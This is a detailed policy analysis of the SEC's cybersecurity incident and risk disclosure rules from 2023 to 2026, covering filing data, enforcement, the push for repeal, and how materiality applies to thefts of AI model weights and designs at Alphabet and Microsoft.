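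The SEC gave companies some protection because they have to make disclosure decisions quickly. A company that files a Form 8-K late can normally lose the use of Form S-3, a short registration form for selling new securities, but a late Item 1.05 report does not cause that loss. Failing to file an Item 1.05 report also does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

These protections apply when a company reports late or not at all, but not when its report is misleading. The SEC also rejected requests to let companies "furnish" the reports rather than "file" them. Under the 1934 Act, investors who relied on a false statement can sue over it more easily if the document was filed.

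Most registrants had to comply with Item 1.05 from 18 December 2023, and smaller ones from 15 June 2024. The SEC estimated that the requirement would produce about 200 reports a year. It had counted 35 filings about material incidents among the more than 71,000 Forms 8-K filed in 2022, when reporting was voluntary.

### Delay for national security

A company can postpone its report if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that announcing the incident would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the original deadline, and the Attorney General can then extend it by up to 30 more. A final extension of up to 60 days is possible in extraordinary circumstances, but only for national security. To delay beyond these 120 days, the company would need a special exemption from the SEC.

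In the example, the three periods would end on 21 May, 20 June and 19 August, so the public might not hear about the 1 March theft until late summer. Insiders who know about the theft still cannot legally trade on that knowledge during that time.

Many commenters wanted a broader exception for any active police investigation, and some wanted other agencies to be able to grant it. The SEC kept the narrower test and left the decision to the Attorney General, though other agencies can ask the Attorney General to act. The SEC made one separate exception for telecoms companies, which can wait up to seven business days after notifying federal investigators if communications rules require it.

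To allow a delay in reporting the theft of a frontier model, the Attorney General has to find that the disclosure itself is dangerous. If a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights, announcing the theft might reveal that American agencies were watching the intruder, and a delay would make sense. If the danger is only that criminals now have the model, publicity may do little to increase it.

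Gerding explained that companies should request delays through the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), under guidelines the Department of Justice issued in December 2023. The SEC's staff also confirmed that a company can ask about a delay without conceding that an incident is material. It can therefore approach the FBI before the four days begin, and it would be sensible to do so.

### Yearly reports under Item 106

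The second half of the 2023 rules applies whether or not a company has been attacked. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general list of what companies must disclose, requires a description of cybersecurity risk management in each annual report. It has applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023. Paragraph (a) contains the definitions, paragraphs (b) and (c) contain the main disclosure requirements, and paragraph (d) requires companies to tag their answers so that software can read and compare them.

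| Paragraph | What the company must describe |
|---|---|
| (b)(1) | How it assesses, identifies and manages material cybersecurity risks, if it has any process for doing so |
| (b)(1)(i) | Whether and how this fits into its wider risk management |
| (b)(1)(ii) | Whether it uses outside assessors, consultants or auditors |
| (b)(1)(iii) | Whether it has a process for risks that come from its suppliers |
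| (b)(2) | Whether these risks, including those from past incidents, have had a material effect on it or probably will, and how |
| (c)(1) | How the board oversees the risks, any committee responsible, and how the directors learn about them |
| (c)(2)(i) | Which managers are responsible, and their relevant expertise |
| (c)(2)(ii) | How those managers keep track of efforts to prevent, detect and deal with incidents |
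| (c)(2)(iii) | Whether they report to the board |

The proposal had asked for much more, including recovery plans, efforts to detect intruders, and changes made after earlier incidents. The SEC removed these after companies complained that the disclosures would give attackers a guide. It also removed a list of risk types that included intellectual property theft, but still offered it as guidance.

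As a result, investors learn more about a company's organisation than about its defences. An AI developer can comply by describing its security chief's career and the committee that receives her reports, without revealing how many people can copy its weights. Paragraph (b)(2) may be the most informative, because a company that has suffered a serious theft must consider every year whether the consequences are still material.

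A company with no security process does not have to say so explicitly. The SEC thought investors could draw their own conclusions if the company did not describe one.

### Companies based abroad

Foreign private issuers, foreign companies that have sold securities in the United States and are not mainly American in ownership and management, have parallel duties. Item 16K of Form 20-F, their annual report, requires the same information as Item 106. The *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), sent by the securities industry association SIFMA and four other trade groups, treats the two items as equivalent in substance.

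The duty to report incidents is weaker. A foreign issuer must send the SEC a Form 6-K about a material incident only if it discloses, or must disclose, the incident abroad, to a stock exchange, or to its investors. It furnishes the form rather than filing it. If the French developer Mistral listed its shares in New York and kept its foreign status, what Americans learned about a theft of its model weights would depend largely on European rules. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, for example, requires companies with securities traded in the EU to announce price-sensitive information promptly. Canadian companies that qualify for a special cross-border system can follow Canadian disclosure standards instead.

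### The two dissents

Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the rules. Most of their objections had appeared in comment letters, so the majority answered them in the adopting release.

Peirce (2023), in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, argued that an attacker could learn from a Form 8-K when the company had discovered the intrusion, how much it knew, and how large a ransom it might pay. Each amendment would then show the company's progress, and other criminals would learn that the company was distracted. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, supported the yearly reports but objected, for similar reasons, to publicity before a company had contained an incident, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*.

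The SEC accepted that some risk of tipping off attackers remained but thought that investors' need for timely information justified it. It noted that it had limited the required content to the incident's basic details and effects. It also cited two studies that found no sign that more detailed disclosures led to more attacks, but warned that the findings might not apply to the new rules. The studies are weak evidence on Peirce's main point because they examined companies' general descriptions of risk, and a paragraph in an annual report is less dangerous than an announcement made while an intruder is still inside the network.

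Peirce also expected early reports to mislead investors, who might panic over a vague filing when a full assessment would have reassured them. The SEC replied that waiting would cause more mispricing because people would be trading without knowing about the incident at all, but it could not measure either effect. The filing deadline starts to run only once a company knows enough to call an incident material, so the company should seldom have to publish a pure guess. However, this also weakens the claim that the rule informs investors quickly.

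Peirce thought that getting the Attorney General's approval for a delay within four days would be "quite a feat". Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Final Rule*, could not see why a threat to national security should stop mattering after 120 days, when companies can withhold classified information indefinitely. The SEC answered that the exemption for classified information still applies and that it can grant more time itself. Uyeda added that most investors own shares in many companies and might prefer a delay if the news could cause a wider panic. That argument can also support disclosure, since the same investors benefit if an early warning helps their other companies fix the same vulnerability.

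More broadly, Uyeda complained that the SEC had singled out cybersecurity. Companies would have to describe the qualifications of the managers responsible for it, but not of those responsible for product development or supply chains, which often matter more to the share price. Item 1.05 also required companies to predict an incident's effects, although a company reporting a major acquisition on the same form need not predict how it will turn out. The SEC had some precedent for singling out one kind of risk, having required figures on market risks such as interest rates since 1997. Its main justification was that cyberattacks were becoming more common and more expensive while companies still under-reported them. It did not really explain why cybersecurity deserved more attention than the other risks Uyeda named.

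Peirce accused the majority of abandoning financial materiality as the limit on required disclosures, and of writing a checklist for running a security department. The SEC responded that Congress had let it require any information "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors", and that the SEC was indifferent to how companies managed their risks. Her objection is stronger against Item 106 than against Item 1.05, which applies only to material incidents. Item 106's requirement to describe the board's oversight has no materiality limit, because the SEC reasoned that investors would want to know if directors chose to oversee a risk.

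One commenter had estimated that the proposed rules would cost up to $523 million in the first year and $308 million a year after that. The SEC considered this far too high, partly because it had since cut the rules back. It estimated that paperwork would require about $16 million a year in professional fees and 65,000 hours of companies' own time, but did not present this as the full cost. Incident reports on Form 8-K accounted for only $270,000 of the fees, and nearly all the rest came from the yearly descriptions.

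Peirce was still questioning the four-day deadline in 2025, according to Baker Botts' *SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce Raises Concerns Over Cyber Disclosure Rules*. In April 2026 SIFMA and four banking associations asked the SEC to repeal both items or narrow them considerably, as Gharia (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*.

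## The SEC rules in practice, 2023 to 2026

The SEC expected companies to file about 200 incident reports a year under Item 1.05. In roughly the first year, through the end of 2024, 26 companies filed one, according to *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), signed by Consumer Reports and three other consumer and privacy groups, puts the number at 27.

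Perhaps few incidents are material, or perhaps companies are slow to call them material. Outsiders can't tell which, because a company doesn't have to publish its decision that an incident is immaterial. The reports companies did file show that many were unsure what the item was for.

### Early reports and the May 2024 statement

V.F. Corporation, which owns the clothing brands Vans and The North Face, filed one of the first reports in December 2023, after attackers encrypted some of its computers and disrupted its orders shortly before Christmas. V.F. wrote that it did not yet know the incident's full scope and had not decided whether the incident was reasonably likely to materially affect its finances.

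On 5 January 2024 the SEC's staff sent V.F. the first comment letter under the new rules. A comment letter is a written request to explain or improve a filing. The staff asked which parts of the business the attack had affected and told V.F. to describe all the material effects, giving damage to its reputation and vendor relationships as examples. V.F. amended its report two weeks later, giving more detail about the scope of the attack but adding no material effects.

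Many companies that filed in early 2024, including Microsoft, likewise reported no material effect on their finances. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the April letter from five financial trade associations, attributes these filings to companies' fear that the SEC would second-guess them. That is plausible, since a company that waits may have to defend the delay later, whereas reporting too early carries no obvious penalty. The materiality test also covers reputation and competitiveness, so managers could reasonably think an incident important to investors before they saw any effect on revenue.

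But if companies report immaterial incidents under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", investors can't tell which reports matter. On 21 May 2024 Gerding, as head of the SEC division that reviews filings, asked companies to put voluntary reports under Item 8.01, the part of Form 8-K for other events. He did not want to discourage such reports, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*. If a company later decides that an incident it reported under Item 8.01 is material, it has four business days to file again under Item 1.05. If an incident is plainly material but the company can't yet describe its effects, the company should file under Item 1.05 at once and add the effects in an amendment.

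The staff then reviewed the existing reports and sent 14 comment letters between late May and late July. AT&T received one on 26 July. It had reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers, but also said it had not determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material effects that it needed to disclose. The staff rejected this argument in an unusually long closing letter.

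The disagreement matters for thefts of intellectual property. A developer whose model weights are stolen may be sure that investors would want to know, but it may not be able to point to a lost customer until much later. Under Gerding's statement, it should report the theft under Item 1.05 straight away. After the AT&T letter, its lawyers may prefer to wait until they can name a likely effect, or to use Item 8.01, which has no deadline.

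### How filings changed

Companies responded quickly to the statement.

| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 (mandatory) | Companies using Item 8.01 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 17 | 6 |
| Rest of 2024 | 9 | 28 |
| January 2025 to about mid-2026 | 20 | 22 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Debevoise. Three companies appear in both columns because they used Item 8.01 first and Item 1.05 later. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites the law firm's running tracker for totals of 29 and 50 in the two years after the statement. The last row shows those totals minus the portion from 2024.

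SIFMA also counts about 50 voluntary filings since the statement, and calculates that Item 1.05 filings more than halved in 2025. It says companies increasingly choose Item 8.01, and concludes that the mandatory item is unnecessary. The table doesn't show that trend. The share of reports using Item 1.05 rose from about a quarter in the months after the statement to nearly half since the start of 2025. If the number of Item 1.05 filings did halve in 2025, it must have recovered in early 2026, unless SIFMA and the tracker count differently.

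Item 1.05 reports also became more informative. Only two of the 17 companies that filed before the statement identified a material impact in their first report, compared with five of the nine that filed afterwards in 2024. Two more companies reported one in an amendment, bringing the total to nine of 26, or 35 per cent.

Companies still read the test loosely, as the three that switched items show. One decided its incident was likely to have a material effect on its results. Another found a material effect on its operations but not on its overall finances. The third reported no material effect on its finances but listed risks such as litigation and changes in customer behaviour.

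### What investors learn, and how soon

Half the companies reported within 4.5 business days of detecting the incident. The average was 7.88 business days, because a few took much longer. The SEC's average for 2021 was 80 days. The difference is large enough to suggest that the rule made companies report faster, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the older one covers many kinds of breach and disclosure.

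Some of that speed came from companies that filed before deciding whether the incident was material, and the figures leave out companies that are still deciding. Debevoise advises clients not to rush, since the SEC allows time for a reasonable investigation. That advice is less neutral than the firm's counts, because the firm represents companies that have to make these decisions and helped prepare one of the letters urging the SEC to repeal the rule.

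Companies most often disclosed that an intruder had accessed their data. Twenty of the 26 did so, but only six of them described the data, or what the intruder was after, in their first report. Another nine did so in an amendment. About two-thirds of the companies disclosed disruption to their operations, and in 14 cases the company's own response caused at least part of it, for example when staff shut systems down to contain an attack. Six companies gave some indication of who the attacker was, and none disclosed paying a ransom.

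Investors will therefore often have to wait for an amendment to learn exactly what an intruder stole, and may never find out. Half of the companies filed at least one amendment. An amendment can also correct a mistake, as when one company first blamed a nation state and later concluded that the intruder was a criminal gang. That difference would matter a good deal to anyone judging the theft of an AI model.

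There are too few reports for share prices to show whether investors find them useful, unless the average effect is larger than expected. Suppose the average loss is 0.84 per cent over three days, the figure the SEC cited in 2023, and a typical share moves about 4 per cent relative to comparable shares in that time for unrelated reasons. The average for 26 companies would then vary by about 4/√26, or 0.8 per cent, by chance. A researcher would need around 180 reports to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and collecting that many would take about ten years at the current rate.

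### Delays for national security

The Department of Justice has allowed companies to delay reports in at least two cases. In one, AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have its call records. The department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June, and AT&T filed its report on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim.

The second case is closer to a theft of model weights. F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products direct and protect network traffic for large organisations. On 9 August 2025 it learned that hackers working for a foreign state had been inside its systems for a long time. They had copied some of the source code for BIG-IP, along with information about security flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. The department approved a delay on 12 September. F5 announced the theft and released fixes for its products on 15 October.

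Here the delay worked as the SEC intended. If F5 had announced in September that someone had a list of unfixed flaws in its products, customers would have known they were at risk but could have done little about it.

The announcement also shows that investors can care about stolen code even when a company's business is running normally. F5 reported that the incident had not materially affected its operations and that it was still assessing the financial effect. Its shares fell by more than 10 per cent the next day. Later that month it forecast revenue growth of 0 to 4 per cent for its new financial year, and expected some customers to delay purchases while they checked their own systems. A developer whose weights were stolen might see a similar drop if customers doubted its security, though a copied model does not by itself put customers' networks at risk as a flaw in BIG-IP does.

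SIFMA considers the delay procedure too narrow and too complicated. A company must supply detailed information while its staff are still investigating, and officials have only four business days to respond. Most state breach-notification laws let police delay a notice on easier terms. AT&T and F5 both obtained delays, but they are large companies with plenty of lawyers. Their approvals do not show how a smaller company would fare, or how many requests the Justice Department has turned down.

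### Enforcement

When Debevoise published its review in February 2025, the SEC had not brought any case for violating Item 1.05. The agency's main cyber cases concerned older incidents, and it brought them under general rules against misleading investors.

Several cases arose from the same attack. In 2020 hackers, whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Thousands of customers installed the update, and the hackers used it to break into some of their networks. On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies that it accused of playing down what the hackers had done to them.

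| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described the intrusion and the resulting risks in generic terms |
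| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of source code the hackers had taken, or how many encrypted credentials they had accessed |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The Mimecast settlement is the most relevant to AI developers. Mimecast had told investors that code was stolen, but the SEC considered the disclosure misleading because it left out what the code was for. By the same reasoning, a developer would be taking a legal risk if it reported the loss of "some proprietary files" when it knew that they were the weights of its main model.

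Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda dissented from the settlements, as they had from the 2023 rules. They thought the SEC should treat hacked companies as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one." Being a victim doesn't excuse a company from giving investors an accurate account, but the dissenters had a point that companies will fill their reports with trivia if the SEC punishes them for omitting details that look important only in hindsight.

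In December 2024 the bank Flagstar paid about $3.5 million over misleading statements about a 2021 breach. According to Debevoise, the SEC also found that Flagstar's procedures did not explain how to assess whether an incident was material, or who should do so. If a newly listed company has the same gap, its engineers may discover a theft immediately, but the four-day disclosure period may not start for weeks because nobody has decided who judges materiality.

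The SEC was less successful against SolarWinds itself. In October 2023 it sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of exaggerating the company's security before the attack and minimising the attack afterwards. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024. He held that the SEC could not use a law on internal accounting controls to punish weak cybersecurity, because those controls exist to keep financial records accurate. He also dismissed the claims about how SolarWinds had first announced the attack, because he thought they relied on hindsight. The surviving claims were mainly about a description of security practices on the company's website. The SEC dropped them on 20 November 2025 and cannot sue again on the same grounds.

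After these cases, a company faces more risk from a false or incomplete statement than from weak security. It also faces less risk from the SEC than in 2024, because Paul Atkins, who replaced Gary Gensler as chair in 2025, is working to reduce regulation.

### The campaign for repeal

The financial industry saw an opportunity in the change of leadership. On 22 May 2025 five trade associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 and the equivalent duty for foreign companies. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) gives six reasons:

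- public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the government
- the procedure for delaying a report is too narrow
- companies are confused about when to file
- ransomware gangs use the rule to put pressure on victims
- early reports can harm a company's insurance and legal position
- employees and business partners may become reluctant to share information

In January 2026 Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K. The same associations responded in April with the letter that also opposed the yearly descriptions under Item 106. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) likewise asked the SEC to rescind its cybersecurity requirements.

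In its *SEC Solicitation of Public Comment on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, writing on behalf of pension funds and other large investors with about $5.2 trillion in assets, asked the SEC to leave Item 106 unchanged because it thought companies had not had enough experience with the rules to justify a change.

**Help for attackers.** The Bank Policy Institute, one of the five associations, argued in a 2026 blog post that AI lets attackers turn a public report into a working attack at machine speed. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told American Banker that it was "a stretch" to call the reports a roadmap, since companies don't have to disclose which flaw the intruder used or how they got in.

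Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America, another of the associations, makes a better version of the argument. She thinks that even a report without technical detail shows an automated attacker which company is vulnerable, and that the SEC's searchable database is a convenient list of targets. As counterevidence, American Banker cited a 2024 British government assessment and a January 2025 Google report, which both found that AI mostly helped attackers with familiar methods. Those assessments are out of date, because AI models have become much better at hacking since then.

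However, better AI also makes these disclosures less useful to attackers. An attacker who can easily scan every listed company for weaknesses has less need for a list of a few dozen that have already been hacked and whose security staff are on alert. The best evidence of harm would be cases in which other attackers targeted companies because they had filed a report. In its April letter, SIFMA calls early disclosure a gift to such attackers but names no company that was targeted this way. The risk is credible, particularly for a company that has not yet fixed the vulnerability, but there is little evidence that it has caused much harm so far.

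The letter's security argument against Item 106 is weaker. SIFMA complains that companies' yearly descriptions have become too alike to be of much use to investors, and also that they reveal enough to help attackers. It is hard to see how near-identical descriptions could reveal much about any one company. The letter's best example is that a company may name the officers in charge of security, whom criminals could then impersonate, but many companies publish those names anyway.

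**Premature disclosure.** SIFMA objects that companies have to publish while an attack is ongoing and the facts are changing. The filing record partly supports this, since half of the early filers had to amend their reports and one blamed the wrong kind of attacker. But several of the vaguest reports came from companies that did not have to file yet because they had not decided whether the incident was material. Gerding's statement dealt with much of that problem.

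Consumer Reports replied that waiting until a company had fixed everything could leave investors uninformed for months or years. It cited an IBM study in which breaches took an average of 258 days to contain, a figure that overstates the delay because it includes the time before the company noticed the breach. Containment after detection took 64 days on average, which is still a long time for people to trade a company's shares without knowing about a material breach. Consumer Reports also pointed out that the attacks on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare all became public well before the companies had recovered, and that repairs and criminal investigations continued regardless.

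SIFMA adds that shareholders who sue, or an insurer that wants to refuse a claim, can use an early report as evidence against the company. Consumer Reports cited a security executive's finding that, by February 2025, nobody had sued as a result of the new disclosures. That covers barely a year, and securities lawsuits can take time to arrive. As a fallback to repeal, the associations want the SEC to confirm that the legal protection for forward-looking statements covers a company's predictions about an incident, which would address part of the concern.

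**Extortion.** In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV, also known as BlackCat, complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a Californian company that makes software for lenders, had failed to report a breach within four days, though AlphV had carried out the breach itself. The complaint had no legal force, since the duty to report did not begin until the following month. The gang had also misunderstood the deadline, which would have run from MeridianLink's decision that the breach was material. MeridianLink said it had found no evidence of access to its main platforms.

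Even so, the gang clearly thought the threat was worth making. Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner and former SEC enforcement official, told American Banker that attackers have cited the rule in negotiations with other victims. He added that a report under Item 1.05 strengthens the attacker's position, because it confirms that the victim considers the theft or disruption material.

Consumer Reports answered that the rule gives an attacker no leverage. If the incident is immaterial, the company has nothing to report, and if it is material, the company must report it whether or not it pays. This argument holds for the threat to expose a breach, which loses value once the company has to announce it anyway. But it doesn't address Liebermann's second point, and it doesn't cover the period when a company is still deciding whether an incident is material and would rather not have the SEC asking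 questions. Ransomware gangs were already threatening to publish stolen files and keep systems locked, so the rule probably adds a little to their leverage in some negotiations and removes a little in others.

**Redundancy.** Companies do face many reporting duties. SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* cites a 2023 government count of 45 federal requirements run by 22 agencies. Financial institutions face at least ten confidential ones, according to the April letter. The associations also lobbied Congress to renew a 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information in confidence.

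But investors don't see confidential reports. Dalton accepts that confidential and public disclosure differ in principle, but objects that the associations treat them as substitutes when they are "complementary". Many listed companies outside banking also have no regulator like a bank supervisor, so for them repeal would remove a requirement that doesn't merely duplicate another.

The associations' stronger claim is that Item 8.01 and the older disclosure rules would be enough to inform investors. Since the May 2024 statement, companies have made more reports under Item 8.01 than under Item 1.05. But the mandatory rule was in force throughout that time, so a company that stayed silent risked having to explain itself later. After repeal, the most forthcoming companies might behave much as they do now, but the others would be freer to delay disclosure.

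Of the four arguments, the complaint about premature disclosure has the most support in the filing record and is the easiest for the SEC to address by adjusting the rule. Supporters of full repeal rely mostly on harms they predict but have not documented.

### Proposals as of December 2026

By December 2026 the SEC had not proposed any change to Item 1.05 or Item 106, although it had proposed changes to other rules. Haughey (2026), in *Securities Alert*, lists its proposals up to 1 September, which include optional half-yearly reporting and the repeal of its climate disclosure rules. In November the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed changes to several other items of Regulation S-K. Haughey also expects a broader proposal on disclosure practices, probably not before 2027. That proposal would be a natural place to deal with cybersecurity.

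The SEC may well be sympathetic to the associations. Peirce belongs to its majority, and Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106. If the SEC repealed Item 1.05 and also let companies report every six months, investors might wait much longer to hear about a breach, because the older rules the associations prefer rely heavily on regular reports.

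## AI divisions inside large public companies

Alphabet and Microsoft file reports with the SEC, but their AI divisions, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, do not. If an intruder broke into one of these divisions, managers at the parent company would have to decide whether its investors would consider the incident important. A theft that could ruin an independent lab might make little difference to a company with several hundred billion dollars of revenue.

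The accounts also make AI research hard to value. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report filed with the SEC on 5 February 2026, gives separate results for Google Services (mostly advertising), Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures. It puts the research that produces Alphabet's frontier models under "Alphabet-level activities", a central category. Investors cannot look up what the models earn because the money comes through other products such as search and cloud computing.

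Microsoft's AI business had an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $37 billion in the quarter to March 2026. That is about a ninth of the $331.8 billion in revenue that Microsoft (2026) reported for the year to June, but the run rate covers AI sales across the whole company, not just the Microsoft AI division.

### The same theft at two companies

Suppose someone steals a frontier model's weights, and rivals running the copy take enough business to cut the developer's operating income by $2 billion over a year. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before investment gains and tax. If the developer were Alphabet, whose operating income was $129.0 billion in 2025, that would be a 1.6 per cent drop.

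A stand-alone lab with revenue of $35 billion, the amount OpenAI expects for 2026, would earn $11.2 billion if it kept 32 per cent of its revenue as operating income, as Alphabet did. The same theft would cost it 18 per cent of that income. The assumed margin is generous, since frontier labs have spent heavily and often lost money.

| Lost operating income | Share of Alphabet's | Share of the lab's |
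|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| $2 billion | 1.6% | 18% |
| $6.5 billion | 5.0% | 58% |

Accountants often use 5 per cent of income as a first test of whether an error in a company's accounts is material. By that rule, a theft would have to cost Alphabet about $6.5 billion, more than half of the lab's operating income, to be material. But the SEC refused to set such a threshold for cyber incidents, and its staff had already warned against relying on the 5 per cent rule alone in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, issued in 1999. Under the bulletin, a small error can be material if, for example, it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or concerns a part of the business that the company has identified as important.

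The bulletin is about accounting errors, but the same reasoning could make a theft of model weights material to Alphabet. The company says it has been "AI-first" since 2016, and it tells investors that all 15 of its products with at least half a billion users rely on its Gemini models. It also sells security, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which protects data stored in the cloud. Customers might hesitate to buy protection from a firm that had failed to protect its own model weights.

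In the summary of its 2025 results, Alphabet drew investors' attention to a $2.1 billion charge for employee pay at Waymo, its self-driving car business. Companies include a lot of detail when they explain yearly results, so this doesn't prove that a loss of the same size would require a Form 8-K. But Alphabet would find it awkward to argue that investors have no interest in sums of that size.

Yearly income may also be the wrong comparison, because shareholders pay for future profits as well. In June 2025 outside investors held Alphabet shares worth about $1.9 trillion. If news of a theft lowered the share price by 1 per cent, those investors would lose $19 billion, more than nine times the income lost in the example.

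Alphabet's lawyers could reasonably argue the other side. A company whose weights are stolen can still run its model, and developers usually replace a frontier model within a year or so. A thief could not openly sell access to a copy of Gemini in the United States. Advertising brought in 73 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, and a copied model would not give a rival Google's users or advertisers. Google Cloud, which sells access to the models and accounted for about 15 per cent of revenue, would probably be the most exposed business.

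Managers could therefore reach either conclusion in good faith, and much would depend on who had the weights. A criminal gang using them to write fraudulent emails might do great harm to the public without taking any of Alphabet's customers, while a well-funded foreign competitor might take customers without doing the public much harm.

### Microsoft and the Russian intrusion

On Friday 12 January 2024, Microsoft discovered that hackers had been reading some of its employees' email since late November. They had used a password spray, trying a few common passwords on many accounts, to get into an old test account. Its permissions let them open the mailboxes of senior executives and of staff in security, legal and other departments, and they copied some emails and documents. Microsoft shut them out of the mailboxes around the end of the next day. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group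 backed by the Russian state, and found that they had first been looking for information about the group itself.

Microsoft reported the intrusion under Item 1.05 on 19 January, the fourth business day after discovering it, but its *Form 8-K* (2024) did not call the incident material. The company wrote that the intrusion had not had a material impact on its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether a material effect on its finances was reasonably likely.

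The company did not explain why it had filed under the item for material incidents, though investors in a company that sells security products could well worry about spies reading its executives' email. Under the statement Gerding issued that May, a company in the same position would have been encouraged to use the voluntary Item 8.01.

The most useful information about AI was in a blog post that Microsoft attached to the form. The company wrote that it had no evidence so far that the hackers had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. It furnished the post rather than filing it, so investors would have found it harder to sue if that assurance had been false.

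Part of the assurance was out of date within seven weeks. On 8 March, Microsoft disclosed in an amended filing, *Form 8-K/A*, that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its internal systems and source code repositories. Some of the emails contained passwords or similar secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was warning those customers. The hackers were still attacking, and in February they had increased some kinds of attack, such as password sprays, as much as tenfold.

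Microsoft added that it had found no evidence of a breach in the systems it hosts for customers, but it did not repeat the assurance about AI systems. The omission may mean nothing, since the March post was an update with a different focus. But developers keep AI training code in repositories, like other code, and outsiders cannot tell from the amendment whether the hackers entered a repository containing it.

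Microsoft's wording on materiality barely changed between January and March. In January the company had not determined "whether" the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. In March it had not determined "that" the incident was reasonably likely to have such an effect, which is slightly closer to a denial. Given Microsoft's size, either position was easy to defend in purely financial terms, even though a foreign intelligence service had accessed some of its code.

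Microsoft itself quickly told investors and the public about the intrusion, although other disclosures added details. In April 2024 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published an order revealing that the hackers had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies. In June, Microsoft (2024) attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and described it as one reason for expanding a company-wide security programme.

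### The theft of Google's AI designs

Alphabet filed no incident report after an engineer, Linwei Ding, stole confidential designs for the data centres where Google trains its AI models, and the public learned of the theft from prosecutors.

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs those data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors believed he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. They believed this got around the system Google used to detect confidential data leaving its network, and that he uploaded more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023.

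During that period, a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and he then founded his own AI company in China. He assured potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work.

The stolen files covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built from other chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They contained no model weights and were closer to the research secrets that RAND calls algorithmic insights, since a rival would have needed money, engineers and a chip manufacturer to use them.

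According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads at the end of December 2023, less than two weeks after Item 1.05 took effect. The theft probably met the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident, because Ding had permission to see the files at work but not to copy them to a private account. If so, Alphabet had to decide whether it was material. The theft did not become public until 6 March 2024, about ten weeks after Google discovered the uploads, when the FBI arrested Ding and prosecutors unsealed the charges. Google said at the time that it had investigated the theft itself and quickly referred it to law enforcement.

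Alphabet has not published its reasoning about materiality. The theft was arguably material, because the company describes its AI infrastructure to investors as "a key differentiator". Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). But Ding had kept the files in his own account for most of the time, and Alphabet may have had no sign that a serious competitor possessed them. A young company with a few hundred documents was also a long way from matching Google's data centres.

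On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In a statement quoted in Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026), Google thanked the jurors and addressed the importance of punishing such thefts, but did not say what this one had cost.

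On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret convictions, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description supports Alphabet's apparent view that the theft was immaterial, but the company had to assess the theft soon after discovering it, without the evidence the judge heard at trial.

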